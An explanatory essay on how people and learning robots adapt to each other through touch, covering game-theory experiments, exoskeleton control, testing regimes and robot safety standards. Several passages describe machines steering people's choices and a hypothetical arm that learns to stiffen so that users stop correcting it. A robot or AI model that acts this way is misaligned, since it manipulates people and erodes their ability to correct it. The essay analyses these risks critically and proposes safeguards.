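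Suppose someone wants the coffee cup 10 centimetres lower, but the arm makes only half the change that each push indicates. After a few trips, the person learns to exaggerate and pushes as if they wanted 20. If an engineer then doubles the learning rate, the next push lowers the cup by 20 centimetres, twice as far as the person wants. The size of a push depends on how the person expects the arm to respond, as well as on what they want.

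*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* models adaptation by letting the person's reward function change as they learn what the robot can do. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It suits co-adaptation because neither side's behaviour can be understood without the other's.

### Two people pushing a sofa

In an invented example, two people push a sofa across a room. Both would like a combined push of 100 newtons, but each also dislikes effort:

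cost = (100 − combined push)² + (own push)²

A person's *best response* is the action that costs them least, given what their partner is doing. Here it is half of whatever the partner leaves undone:

best push = (100 − partner's push) / 2

At a *Nash equilibrium*, each person's action is the best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing only their own action. The two people here reach it when each pushes with 33 newtons.

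In a *leader-follower equilibrium* (also called a Stackelberg equilibrium), the leader commits first, knowing how the follower will respond. If the leader pushes with only 20 newtons, the follower's best response is to push with 40, so the leader can push less.

| | First person's push | Second person's push | First person's cost | Second person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 33 N | 33 N | 2,222 | 2,222 |
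| First person leads | 20 N | 40 N | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Full cooperation | 40 N | 40 N | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Both do better by cooperating than at the Nash equilibrium, but cooperation isn't stable. If one person pushes with 40 newtons, the other does best by easing off to 30.

The first person has the same preferences in every row, but their push ranges from 20 to 40 newtons. A robot that treated the push as a direct measure of how much they care about moving the sofa would get three different estimates.

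Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, tested such predictions with real forces. People worked in pairs, each pushing a robot handle forwards to a target bar against a simulated spring. They could touch the bar anywhere along its width, and their two positions together set the stiffness of both springs. Moving towards one edge softened a person's own spring and stiffened their partner's. All eight pairs tended towards this selfish edge, although both people would have worked less if both had chosen the other edge. Eight other people each played both sides alone, with a handle in each hand, and mostly cooperated.

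A second game, in which two people jointly pulled a virtual mass, gave the same pattern on average, but only four pairs played and their results varied a lot. The players also couldn't see their partner's hand and didn't know how the game linked them. Braun and colleagues note that people cooperate almost half the time in the ordinary version of the first game, the prisoner's dilemma. People who feel only a force may therefore find it harder to cooperate than people who understand the situation. Still, *Haptic Coupling to Negotiate Motion Plans* (2026) suggests that partners use a physical link to simplify a shared task and save effort.

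### How the learning rule changes the outcome

A machine can reach quite different equilibria with the same person, depending on how it learns. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, showed this in three online experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a cursor sideways to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height showed their cost, which depended on their own position, h, and on a number chosen by the machine, m, which they couldn't see:

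person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's ideal is h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, where their cost is zero. The machine's ideal is zero for both.

In the first experiment, the machine kept adjusting m in whichever direction lowered its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest setting, it held m at −0.2. People settled near −0.2 too, which is the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest setting, the machine matched the person's position almost at once. People could then lead, and they moved to about 0.2, where their cost is little more than half as high as at the equilibrium.

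In the second experiment, the machine varied its behaviour slightly between paired trials to estimate how people reacted, then used that estimate to choose its best rule. This made the outcome even better for the person and worse for the machine. The change in how people responded to the machine was statistically significant, but the change in the positions they chose was not.

The third machine worked out how to steer people. It followed the rule m = L × h, tried two slightly different values of L, compared its own costs, and moved L in the cheaper direction. It never estimated what the person wanted. Putting the rule into the person's cost gives

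(½ + 7L²/30 − L/3)h² + (2/15 − 22L/75)h + 12/125

The person can choose only h. The first bracket is always positive, so their best choice is exactly zero when the second bracket is zero:

L = (2/15) × (75/22) = 5/11

The machine started with L at 1, where the person does best at 0.2. With L at 5/11, a small move to the right from zero makes the person worse off directly, but the machine's matching move fully offsets this. The person gains nothing by moving either way, so they stay at zero. The rule then sets m to zero too, which is the machine's ideal.

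If the machine had held still at zero, the person would have moved to −0.13. They stay at zero only because of how the machine would react if they moved. A learner that inferred from this that they prefer zero would be wrong.

The formulas give these costs at each predicted outcome:

| What the machine does | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds still | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
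| Matches the person at once | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates the person's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Searches for the rule that suits it best | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Over ten rounds, people's positions in the third experiment moved towards zero, and by the end the machine's costs weren't significantly above the lowest possible. The person's cost at that point is higher than when they lead, but lower than at the Nash equilibrium. A machine that steers someone determines where they end up, but it doesn't necessarily leave them worse off than a compromise would.

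The participants used a mouse or touchscreen, so no force passed between them and the machine. Someone holding a robot arm can feel what the robot does, so they might notice the steering sooner. They can also get tired or sore, which gives the robot more ways to make one choice easier than another. The researchers also gave participants a quantity to minimize and showed it on the screen for 10 to 14 minutes, while people at home have to work out what they want and may change their minds. The experiments are good evidence that a machine can steer someone with a clear goal, but they don't show how well this would work through touch.

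### A wrist exoskeleton that plays the game

Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, built a controller that treats real physical assistance as a game. People wore a motorised wrist exoskeleton carrying a 1-kilogram load, and bent their wrist up and down to follow a moving target. The controller assumes that they minimise

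person's cost = θ × position error² + effort²

plus a small term for errors in speed. A high θ describes someone who works hard to stay on target. The robot minimises

robot's cost = tracking error + (1.5 − λ) × robot's effort² + (0.5 + λ) × person's effort²

where λ is the assistance setting. With λ at 0, the robot's effort counts three times as much as the person's, and with λ at 1 it is the other way round.

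Every 10 milliseconds, the robot searches for the θ that best explains the person's torque over the last quarter of a second. It then computes the Nash equilibrium for the next second and a half and applies only the first command from that plan.

In the first experiment, ten people alternated between following the target and relaxing. The estimate of θ rose to a steady level within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped quickly when they relaxed, so it tracks whether someone is taking part.

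Another 20 people then did the task both with and without assistance, with λ set to 0.5. Assistance reduced their torque, muscle activity and tracking errors. The estimates of θ were also fairly stable. About 74% of the variation in θ came from differences between people, and 26% from variation within the same person over five assisted trials. But all five trials came from one experiment, so this doesn't show whether a person's θ would stay the same for weeks.

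The same 20 people also tried four values of λ. Each increase lowered their torque and raised the robot's, while position errors hardly changed. People's individual styles largely disappeared at the highest value, λ = 1. Someone who worked harder than average at the lower values was no more likely than anyone else to do so at the highest.

Hafs and colleagues suggest that the estimated cost function could serve as a biomarker of how a person controls their movements. But θ also fell as λ rose, although the task and the people stayed the same. θ therefore describes how someone behaves with a particular robot at a particular setting. A clinic comparing two patients' values would have to use the same setting for both.

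The researchers also see the results as compelling evidence that people interact with the robot in a game-like way. People certainly adjusted to the robot, but slacking would be a simpler explanation, since it also makes people do less when a robot does more. The controller's predictions of human torque were off by about 0.3 newton-metres on average, mostly because they were too low.

The robot was always given the target path, so it only had to learn how hard people would work to follow it. The participants were young adults without known movement problems, and the task involved one joint. It is still unknown whether the approach works for someone whose muscles tighten involuntarily after a stroke.

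### Robots designed to influence people

Some researchers want robots to use people's reactions deliberately. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as robot behaviour that changes what a person does in a way that improves the robot's performance. Its main example is a self-driving car that edges into a lane so that the driver behind makes room.

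The best argument for letting robots influence people's behavior is that some coordination is impossible without it. For example, a self-driving car may never merge if it never edges forward. The way a robot arm holds out an object also affects how a person grasps it, even if nobody planned that effect, so the designer may as well choose a good way to hold it out.

In rehabilitation, the treatment is meant to change what the person does. Hafs and colleagues propose starting with a high λ to guide the movement, then gradually lowering λ so that the patient has to do more. The patient has agreed to that aim, and the method still works if a therapist explains it to them.

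However, the definition that Sagheb and colleagues use doesn't require the person to agree or benefit. Suppose the coffee arm's objective rewards finishing quickly, and the robot can also learn how stiff to be. Corrections take time, and people make fewer of them when the arm is hard to push, so the robot could learn to stiffen whenever someone touches it. The trips would get faster and the corrections would stop, which a careless designer might take as approval. Without being programmed to discourage people, the robot would have found a rule that makes giving in the easiest choice, as the third machine did in the cursor experiments.

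One way to judge such cases is to ask whether the person would still accept the influence if it were explained to them. A patient can still agree to the robot withdrawing help to make them work, but someone who learns that the arm stiffens to stop them complaining will probably want it switched off.

A robot can also learn what people want by influencing what they do. The basic method never acts just to learn what someone wants, but the one in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) does. For example, pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so watching someone mix doesn't show which they are making. The robot picks actions that bring the person sooner to a step where the recipes differ. In simulation and on real robots, the method inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison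 methods.

This approach could spare people a lot of questions. But it also helped a robot catch people in a game of hide-and-seek, where they were trying to hide their plans from it. The method works whether or not someone wants to reveal their goal, so the designer has to decide when the robot may use it. The method also assumes people keep the same goal throughout, which is a poor assumption when the robot is trying to change what they do.

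A robot's influence on people can also wear off. Sagheb and colleagues found that existing methods worked for the first few interactions, after which people learned to avoid or ignore the robot. For example, a driver who has let a car cut in several times may speed up to block it. Their method keeps estimating how people's reactions are changing. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people in a driving simulator, it maintained the robot's influence better over more than 25 interactions. Neither study involved physical contact. The result is useful for coordination but worrying for consent, because learning to avoid or ignore a robot is one way people protect themselves from it.

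### Using force to show what the robot intends

People adapt better when they know what the robot is trying to do, and they can learn this from the force they feel, without needing a screen. The cup-carrying arm's resistance is already a simple example, because it fades as the arm's plan moves towards the person's hand.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, make the resistance depend on direction. While the robot is still unsure of the person's goal, it sets

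damping = 10 × (2 − d × cos(angle))

in newton-seconds per metre. The angle is between the person's direction and the one the robot would choose, and d grows with the robot's confidence. With d at 0, the arm feels the same in every direction, which tells the person that the robot has no preference yet. With d at 1, moving at 10 centimetres per second takes 1 newton in the robot's preferred direction, 2 newtons sideways and 3 newtons the opposite way. Once its confidence passes a threshold, the robot also starts to pull towards the goal.

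Twelve people used this system to pick up stationery with a Franka arm, sometimes changing their minds on the way. They also tried the arm with no assistance, and with ordinary assistance that blended the robot's commands with theirs. Ordinary assistance saved time but didn't make the person's and robot's commands agree more closely. When people wavered between objects, agreement was worse than with no assistance. Adding the guidance improved speed and agreement, and ten of the twelve people preferred it.

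However, they steered the arm by remote control, with either a motorised handle or an ordinary game controller. The game controller couldn't transmit resistance, so its users could only see whether the arm responded slowly or quickly. The guidance also pulled the arm towards the goal, so some of the benefit may come from that help rather than from better understanding.

Force can convey a direction and how firmly the robot holds to it, but not a reason. Someone who feels the arm resist being raised can't tell whether it has learned to stay near the table or is avoiding a lamp. Resistance also makes disagreeing more tiring, so a robot that shows its preference this way also steers the person a little. A designer can limit this by keeping the force just strong enough to feel and removing it when the person keeps pushing against it. The learner also has to account for this force, as it does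 for ordinary damping.

### What people think the robot has learned

People can judge what a robot has learned only from what it does, and they often get it wrong. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots and compared when each robot updated what it knew with when its teacher would have thought it did.

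Some of the robots in the studies that Dallas and colleagues reviewed weren't learning at all, but their scripted movements and glances convinced people that they were. To help the robots learn, people exaggerated their demonstrations or changed the timing. Other robots learned only after the session, so their teachers couldn't see what was missing and tended to give repetitive or overly cautious demonstrations. Dallas and colleagues call their review preliminary and drew its papers from a single reference list, so we can't tell from it how common these problems are.

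Such a mismatch can spoil the learning even when each correction is sensible. The invented coffee robot could take a direct, middle or low path, and one push lowered its weight on height by 0.2 and moved the cup to the middle path. Suppose the person wants the middle path, but the robot saves its corrections and learns from them overnight. The cup is still too high on the second and third trips, so the person pushes it down each time. The robot then treats three corrections of the same fault as three separate reasons to go lower. By morning the weight has fallen by 0.6, and the robot takes the low path.

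The robot could avoid this by treating repeated corrections of an unchanged plan as one correction, but it would then sometimes ignore a person who repeats a correction for emphasis. It could also tell people when it will learn. Dallas and colleagues found that making the learning process visible helps teachers understand it but often gives them more to do, such as answering questions or labelling data.

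### Choosing how the robot adapts

**Speed.** In the first cursor experiment, people did better with a fast machine, but that machine followed one fixed rule that they could learn. A robot that changes its rule as quickly as the person changes theirs can cause trouble. Suppose the cup is 10 centimetres too high, and before the next trip the person and the robot each remove a fraction of the error:

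next error = (1 − person's fraction − robot's fraction) × error

If the cup is 10 centimetres too high and the person and robot each correct 90% of the error, it is 8 centimetres too low on the next trip and 6.4 too high on the one after. Either correction alone would have left it only 1 centimetre too high. If the robot corrects only 10% and the person still corrects 90%, the error disappears on the next trip. The robot should therefore respond promptly to a push but change its objective more slowly than people change their habits. People then have to repeat their corrections for longer, and if the robot is very slow to change, they learn to exaggerate them.

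**Optimising against people's reactions.** A robot needs to predict people's reactions to avoid bumping into them, and a therapy robot may need to shape those reactions. For everyday corrections, it seems safer not to let the robot optimise how strongly it resists, so that it can't make itself harder to correct. The basic method has a similar protection almost by accident, because it plans as if nobody will push the robot again and so can't plan to discourage pushing. This makes the robot somewhat less efficient, like a car that waits for a gap in traffic instead of making one.

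*A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) used a rule much like the steering machine's to find what was best for the person. In the simplest version, the machine holds still in one trial and moves one-for-one with the person in the next. People pull the machine towards the position they want, and it starts the next round from there. If it starts 0.6 from the ideal, the theory predicts a distance of 0.3 after one round and 0.15 after two. In tests with 140 people, again using a mouse and a cost shown on the screen, the method converged consistently. The machine didn't need to know the person's cost function, so the difficulty of measuring what people want doesn't justify optimising only the robot's objective.

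Considering the burden on people can still go wrong if the robot counts only their effort. A person who gives up correcting the robot makes no effort, so a robot that anticipates reactions could score well by making them give up. People in an exoskeleton may also prefer to do more of the work themselves. The person, or a clinician in therapy, should therefore set the balance between their effort and the robot's, and the robot should not learn it from how little they push.

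**Seeing and resetting what the robot learned.** The people in the third cursor experiment couldn't see the machine's actions, so they had little chance of noticing how it was steering them. A home robot could show its new path before using it and keep earlier versions of its objective so that people can restore them. These steps take time. A full reset also erases good lessons along with bad ones, so it helps if people can undo a single change.

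A reset also restores only the robot, so someone who learned to exaggerate their pushes for a sluggish arm will keep doing so, and the robot will overreact to the first few. The robot could learn more cautiously until their pushes settle, but not so cautiously that they have to exaggerate again.

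## Testing a robot that learns from touch

A robot that learns from pushes will have a different objective next month, so testers have to check how it changes as well as how it behaves today. It makes sense to begin with tests that can't hurt anyone and finish with ordinary use. The following order is a suggestion, not an established procedure:

| Stage | What to measure | What counts as failure |
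|---|---|---|
| Test rig | Peak force, lasting force, pressure, time to release a clamp | Any reading above the limit, whatever the robot has learned |
| Simulated people | Wrong-way updates, corrections needed, changes when nobody pushes | Wrong-way updates that later pushes don't repair, or changes without evidence |
| Supervised trials | Corrections needed over time, near misses, comfort, performance without help | An injury, people giving up on correcting the robot, or worse unaided performance than after ordinary training |
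| Monitored use | Injuries, near misses and corrections per hour, emergency stops | An injury, a force above the limit, or corrections that keep rising after an update |

### On a test rig

The rig takes the place of a body part. It has a spring about as stiff as human tissue, a force sensor and a pressure-sensitive film. The robot hits the rig and clamps it while testers record the force and pressure. The newest safety standard for industrial robots specifies how to measure maximum force for one of the two classes of robot it defines, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI.

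A learning robot also has to stay within the limits under objectives it hasn't learned yet. If its objective has three weights and testers try each at a low, middle and high value, they have 27 objectives to test. Testing each objective at six points of contact, with three repeats, takes 486 impacts. With ten weights, it would take more than a million.

Testing the fixed limits directly is much easier. Testers can replace the learner with a program that always sends the fastest and most forceful command it can, and check that the force stays within the limits. They should also trigger an update while the arm is pressing on the rig, and measure how much energy the update adds.

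### With simulated people

Testers never know exactly what a real person wants, but they can decide what a simulated person wants. They can then score each update by that person's true objective:

change = true score of the new plan − true score of the old plan

A negative result is a *wrong-way update*. Suppose a simulated person's true weights are −1 for length and −0.2 for height. In the coffee example, the direct path then scores −0.56, the middle path −0.52 and the low path −0.54. A push that moves the robot from the direct path to the middle one raises the score by 0.04. If an accidental bump then moves the robot to the low path, the score falls by 0.02. Testers who compared only the first and last paths would see an improvement and miss the mistake.

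Some simulated people should push clumsily, for example 30 degrees away from the direction they mean. Others should bump the arm by accident, want something that isn't on the robot's list of features, or exaggerate their pushes when the robot responds slowly. At least one should never push. After a hundred trips with that person, the robot's objective should be unchanged, unless the robot had some other evidence of what they wanted.

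The test is too easy if the simulated people push according to the same formula that the robot uses to interpret pushes, so testers should also use recorded pushes from real people. Testers can repeat simulated runs many times, until rare failures appear. If something goes wrong in one run in 1,000, testers have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 runs.

### Under supervision

When real people first use the robot, a supervisor should hold a stop button, and the force limits should be lower than in the final product. Healthy adults can go first, but the trials should also include the people the robot is for, who may tire quickly, be able to reach the robot's arm from only one side, or have little feeling in their skin.

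The number of corrections should fall as the robot learns, but it also falls when people give up on correcting it. To tell the difference, testers can warn participants that they will plant some mistakes, then have the robot make harmless ones, such as carrying an empty cup too high, and check whether participants still correct it.

Suppose people make six corrections an hour in the first week and one an hour in the fourth. They correct 90% of the planted mistakes in the first week but only 40% in the fourth. If they correct real mistakes at the same rates, the robot made about 6.7 mistakes an hour at first (6 / 0.9) and 2.5 later (1 / 0.4). Its mistakes fell by about 63%, although corrections fell by 83%.

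The right test without help depends on the robot's purpose. For rehabilitation patients, it is the delayed test described earlier. For someone who wears an exoskeleton every day, it is whether they can sit down safely when the power fails. For a household arm, testers can switch off learning for a week. If the user's corrections then rise sharply, the arm was probably making constant small adjustments and hadn't learned a lasting preference.

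### In monitored use

The robot can then go to a small number of homes or workplaces, without a supervisor in the room. Testers should decide beforehand what will end the trial or stop the learning. For example, they could restore an earlier version if corrections per hour double in the week after an update.

The robot can record forces, stops and corrections, but not a bruise that appears the next day. Users therefore need an easy way to report pain and injuries. Testers should also contact them regularly, because people who have stopped using the robot may not bother to say why.

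### What 300 hours without an injury means

Suppose people use a robot for 300 hours and nobody gets hurt. If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate,

probability of no injuries = e^(−rate × hours)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−rate × 300) = 0.05

rate = 3.0 / 300 = 0.01 per hour

The trial therefore can't rule out an injury rate of one per 100 hours. At that rate, an arm that someone uses for two hours a day would injure them about every 50 days. To lower the upper bound to one injury per 10,000 hours, testers would need 30,000 hours without an injury. One injury in the original 300 hours would raise the bound to about 1.6 per 100 hours.

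A robot's injury rate may change as it learns. If ten successive versions each ran for 30 hours, the newest has been tested for only 30 hours, and the upper bound on its injury rate is one injury per 10 hours. Testers can also use the data from older versions if they show that the versions are similar.

The hours may not be independent either. If ten people each used the robot for 30 hours, the trial included only ten people's skin, bones and habits. Even if none of them were injured, the robot could injure as many as 26% of people in 30 hours of use.

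Near misses, such as contacts above 80% of the force limit, give testers more data than injuries do. A drop from 30 near misses to 10 over the same number of hours is very unlikely to be chance, while a drop from one injury to none easily could be. However, near misses predict injuries only if both have the same causes. A pressure sore, for example, can develop without the force ever coming near its limit.

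### Controlling updates after release

A certificate for the robot as shipped covers only the objective it had during testing. Suppose a new arm carries cups 30 centimetres above the table, and its owner gradually teaches it to carry them at 5 centimetres. Its motors and force limits haven't changed, but it now moves through the space where people rest their hands. The original tests may not have covered the arm clamping a hand against the table. Two identical arms can also come to behave quite differently after a few months in different homes.

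**Freezing learning at release** keeps the test results valid the longest, but people have to repeat the same corrections on every trip for as long as they own the robot. The manufacturer could instead let the robot learn during a trip and forget afterwards, but would still have to test what it can learn in one trip.

**Learning within tested bounds** lets the robot adopt any objective in a range that the manufacturer has checked. The manufacturer has to test inside the range as well as at its ends. Suppose the coffee arm's weight on height can vary from 0 to −0.5. The arm takes the direct path at 0 and the low path at −0.5, but between about −0.07 and −0.27 it takes the middle path, which tests at the ends would miss. A neural network has no such weight to limit, so the bounds have to apply to its output, such as the arm's speed, its reach and the size of any learned correction.

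**Retesting each update** means the robot collects corrections, builds a new version and runs it through simulated tests before anyone uses it. This could have caught the failure that Xu and colleagues saw when they updated their correction network in several small steps. But retesting delays learning, so people may repeat their corrections. Over many updates, the robot can also become good at passing one fixed set of tests, so the manufacturer should keep some tests in reserve.

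For most household robots, learning within tested bounds seems the best default. The force limits should stay fixed, and any change to a neural network or to the bounds should require a retest.

All three approaches need a log. For each update, the log should include the version number, the force record, what the robot inferred, and the planned path before and after the update. If someone reports a bruise, an investigator can find out which version was running and which corrections produced that version. The log can also reveal when people are at home and how strong they are, so the owner should control who reads it.

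The robot should keep the version it shipped with and several recent ones, and switch between them only when nobody is touching it. Testers also need to practise the switch, including without an internet connection. An older version may no longer be safe, because the furniture may have moved or the owner may have become weaker since it last ran.

### Which standard covers which robot

The standard that applies depends mainly on where and how people use the robot, so the same arm can need different tests in a factory and in a home.

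- *Industrial robots.* ISO's *Robotics* (2025), better known as ISO 10218-1:2025, covers robots in industrial environments. It excludes medical and healthcare robots, aids for physically impaired people, service robots, consumer products and anything that lifts or transports people.
- *Service and personal-care robots.* ISO 13482, from 2014, covers these. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is the final draft of a new edition, which considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. It doesn't cover industrial or medical uses.
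- *Rehabilitation robots.* Those that are medical devices have a separate international standard, IEC 80601-2-78, from 2019.
- *Balancing robots in industry.* ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is a committee draft, numbered ISO 25785-1, for robots that could fall over without power. These include most walking humanoids. The draft excludes exoskeletons and any use outside industry, for which it points to standards such as ISO 13482.

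ISO is also working on requirements common to industrial and service robots, but the document, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, was still a working draft in April 2026. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on a guide to five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, none of them published at the time of writing.

Companies are announcing robots before these texts are finished. That same month, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid for work close to people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called a milestone for the industry. Buyers will find it harder to compare such safety claims without a finished standard for balancing robots.

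### European rules for machines that change

Standards are usually voluntary, but from 20 January 2027, new machines sold in the European Union will have to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which would include many robots that learn from corrections.

The manufacturer has to assess the hazards present when the machine is sold and those it can foresee from the way the machine is intended to evolve. It also has to set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must communicate what it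 is going to do and why.

These requirements fit learning within tested bounds quite well, and they don't appear to require a new assessment after each ordinary update. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, and that creates or increases a risk serious enough to need certain new protective measures. A learned preference that stays within the planned range probably wouldn't count as one.

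The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that safety components must have an outside assessment before sale if they use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and perform safety functions. An arm that learns its own force limit would probably need this assessment, but this rule probably wouldn't require one for an arm that learns only where to carry the cup while a fixed controller limits its force. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep learning out of the safety functions, but then no outsider has to test whether the arm learns the right preference.

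The European Union's logging rules have a similar gap. Manufacturers must enable logs of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload, and keep data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. These records exist only to prove compliance when a national authority asks. They may not include the corrections from which a robot arm learned to pass closer to someone's hand, so a manufacturer that wants to investigate injuries should record more than the minimum.

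The regulation doesn't apply to machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, or to household appliances covered by EU electrical or radio-equipment law. People could disagree about whether the second exception covers some home robots.

The EU's AI Act now affects these machines mostly indirectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the direct scope of the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). These must reflect the AI Act's rules on automatic logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, which are very important for a robot that keeps learning.

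EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, manufacturers can use standards developed under the AI Act to show they comply, and the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply in full.

### China's humanoid standards

In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft plan to write at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would cover testing, grading of capabilities, safety and ethics. The plan also proposes a unique identifier for each robot, which could help investigators link an accident to a particular machine and its software.

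China's first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) describes them as recommended, so they aren't binding like the EU regulation. One covers platforms for testing robots in simulation. That standard could make results from different companies easier to compare, but it will help with touch only if the simulated contact is realistic.

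The newspaper Beijing Daily (北京日报) gives some of the figures in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A humanoid should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm, and in 85% with soft or fragile ones. Near people, the suggested top speed is 0.5 metres per second, which the newspaper calls a safety red line.

A speed limit is easy to check, but it doesn't limit force. Under ISO's collision formula, a rigid 35-kilogram humanoid that walked into someone's chest at 0.5 metres per second would exert about 340 newtons, more than the 280 newtons ISO allows for a brief impact. A real humanoid would give way somewhat, which would lower the force, but many humanoids are heavier, which would raise it. Testers should therefore measure force as well as speed.

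### What injury records leave out

US workplace-safety records include deaths and serious injuries from industrial robots. In 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor and asked for a restart. The worker watched the robots complete two cycles, then stepped close to one during the third. The robot struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a metal fixture, killing the worker (The Machine Record, *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*). In 2019, a robotic arm struck a worker who was troubleshooting a laser inside a machine with the door closed, rupturing the worker's intestines (The Machine Record, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*).

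Both workers were inside industrial equipment to fix a fault, not guiding a robot by hand. The cases are good evidence that maintenance and restarts are dangerous, but much weaker evidence about household arms or robots that learn. The accounts don't include the contact force, the software version or the number of hours that similar robots had run without an accident, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from them.

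European data may not fill this gap. The European Union requires member states to report accidents and serious "close calls" every five years for the categories of machinery on its higher-risk list, and for other categories that concern them. The list has no general category for robots, so the reports might not include an injury from an ordinary collaborative arm.

There is even less evidence about humanoids. The Israeli news item *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל* (לוי, 2026) relays a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report about several viral incidents, the danger of heavy robots falling on people, and the lack of clear standards. Viral videos are a poor substitute for an injury register because people are more likely to share footage of a dramatic fall than of a bruised wrist.

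A useful register would record minor injuries and near misses as well as serious injuries. For each event, it would include the type of contact, the force, the software version, anything the robot had recently learned and whether the person could pull away. It would also record the total hours of use. Records of adverse events from exoskeletons have similar problems.

Research on humanoid safety also has gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concerned physical safety, and fewer covered cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions. Recent work on physical safety has emphasised avoiding collisions, which is less helpful for a robot that has to touch people to do its job.

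The shortage of cybersecurity research matters particularly for robots that learn, because an attacker who can send a false update may be able to change how the robot moves around people. A visitor could do something similar just by pushing the robot's arm. Tests should therefore include a person who deliberately teaches the robot to do harm, and should check that its fixed limits still hold and that its owner can undo what it learned.
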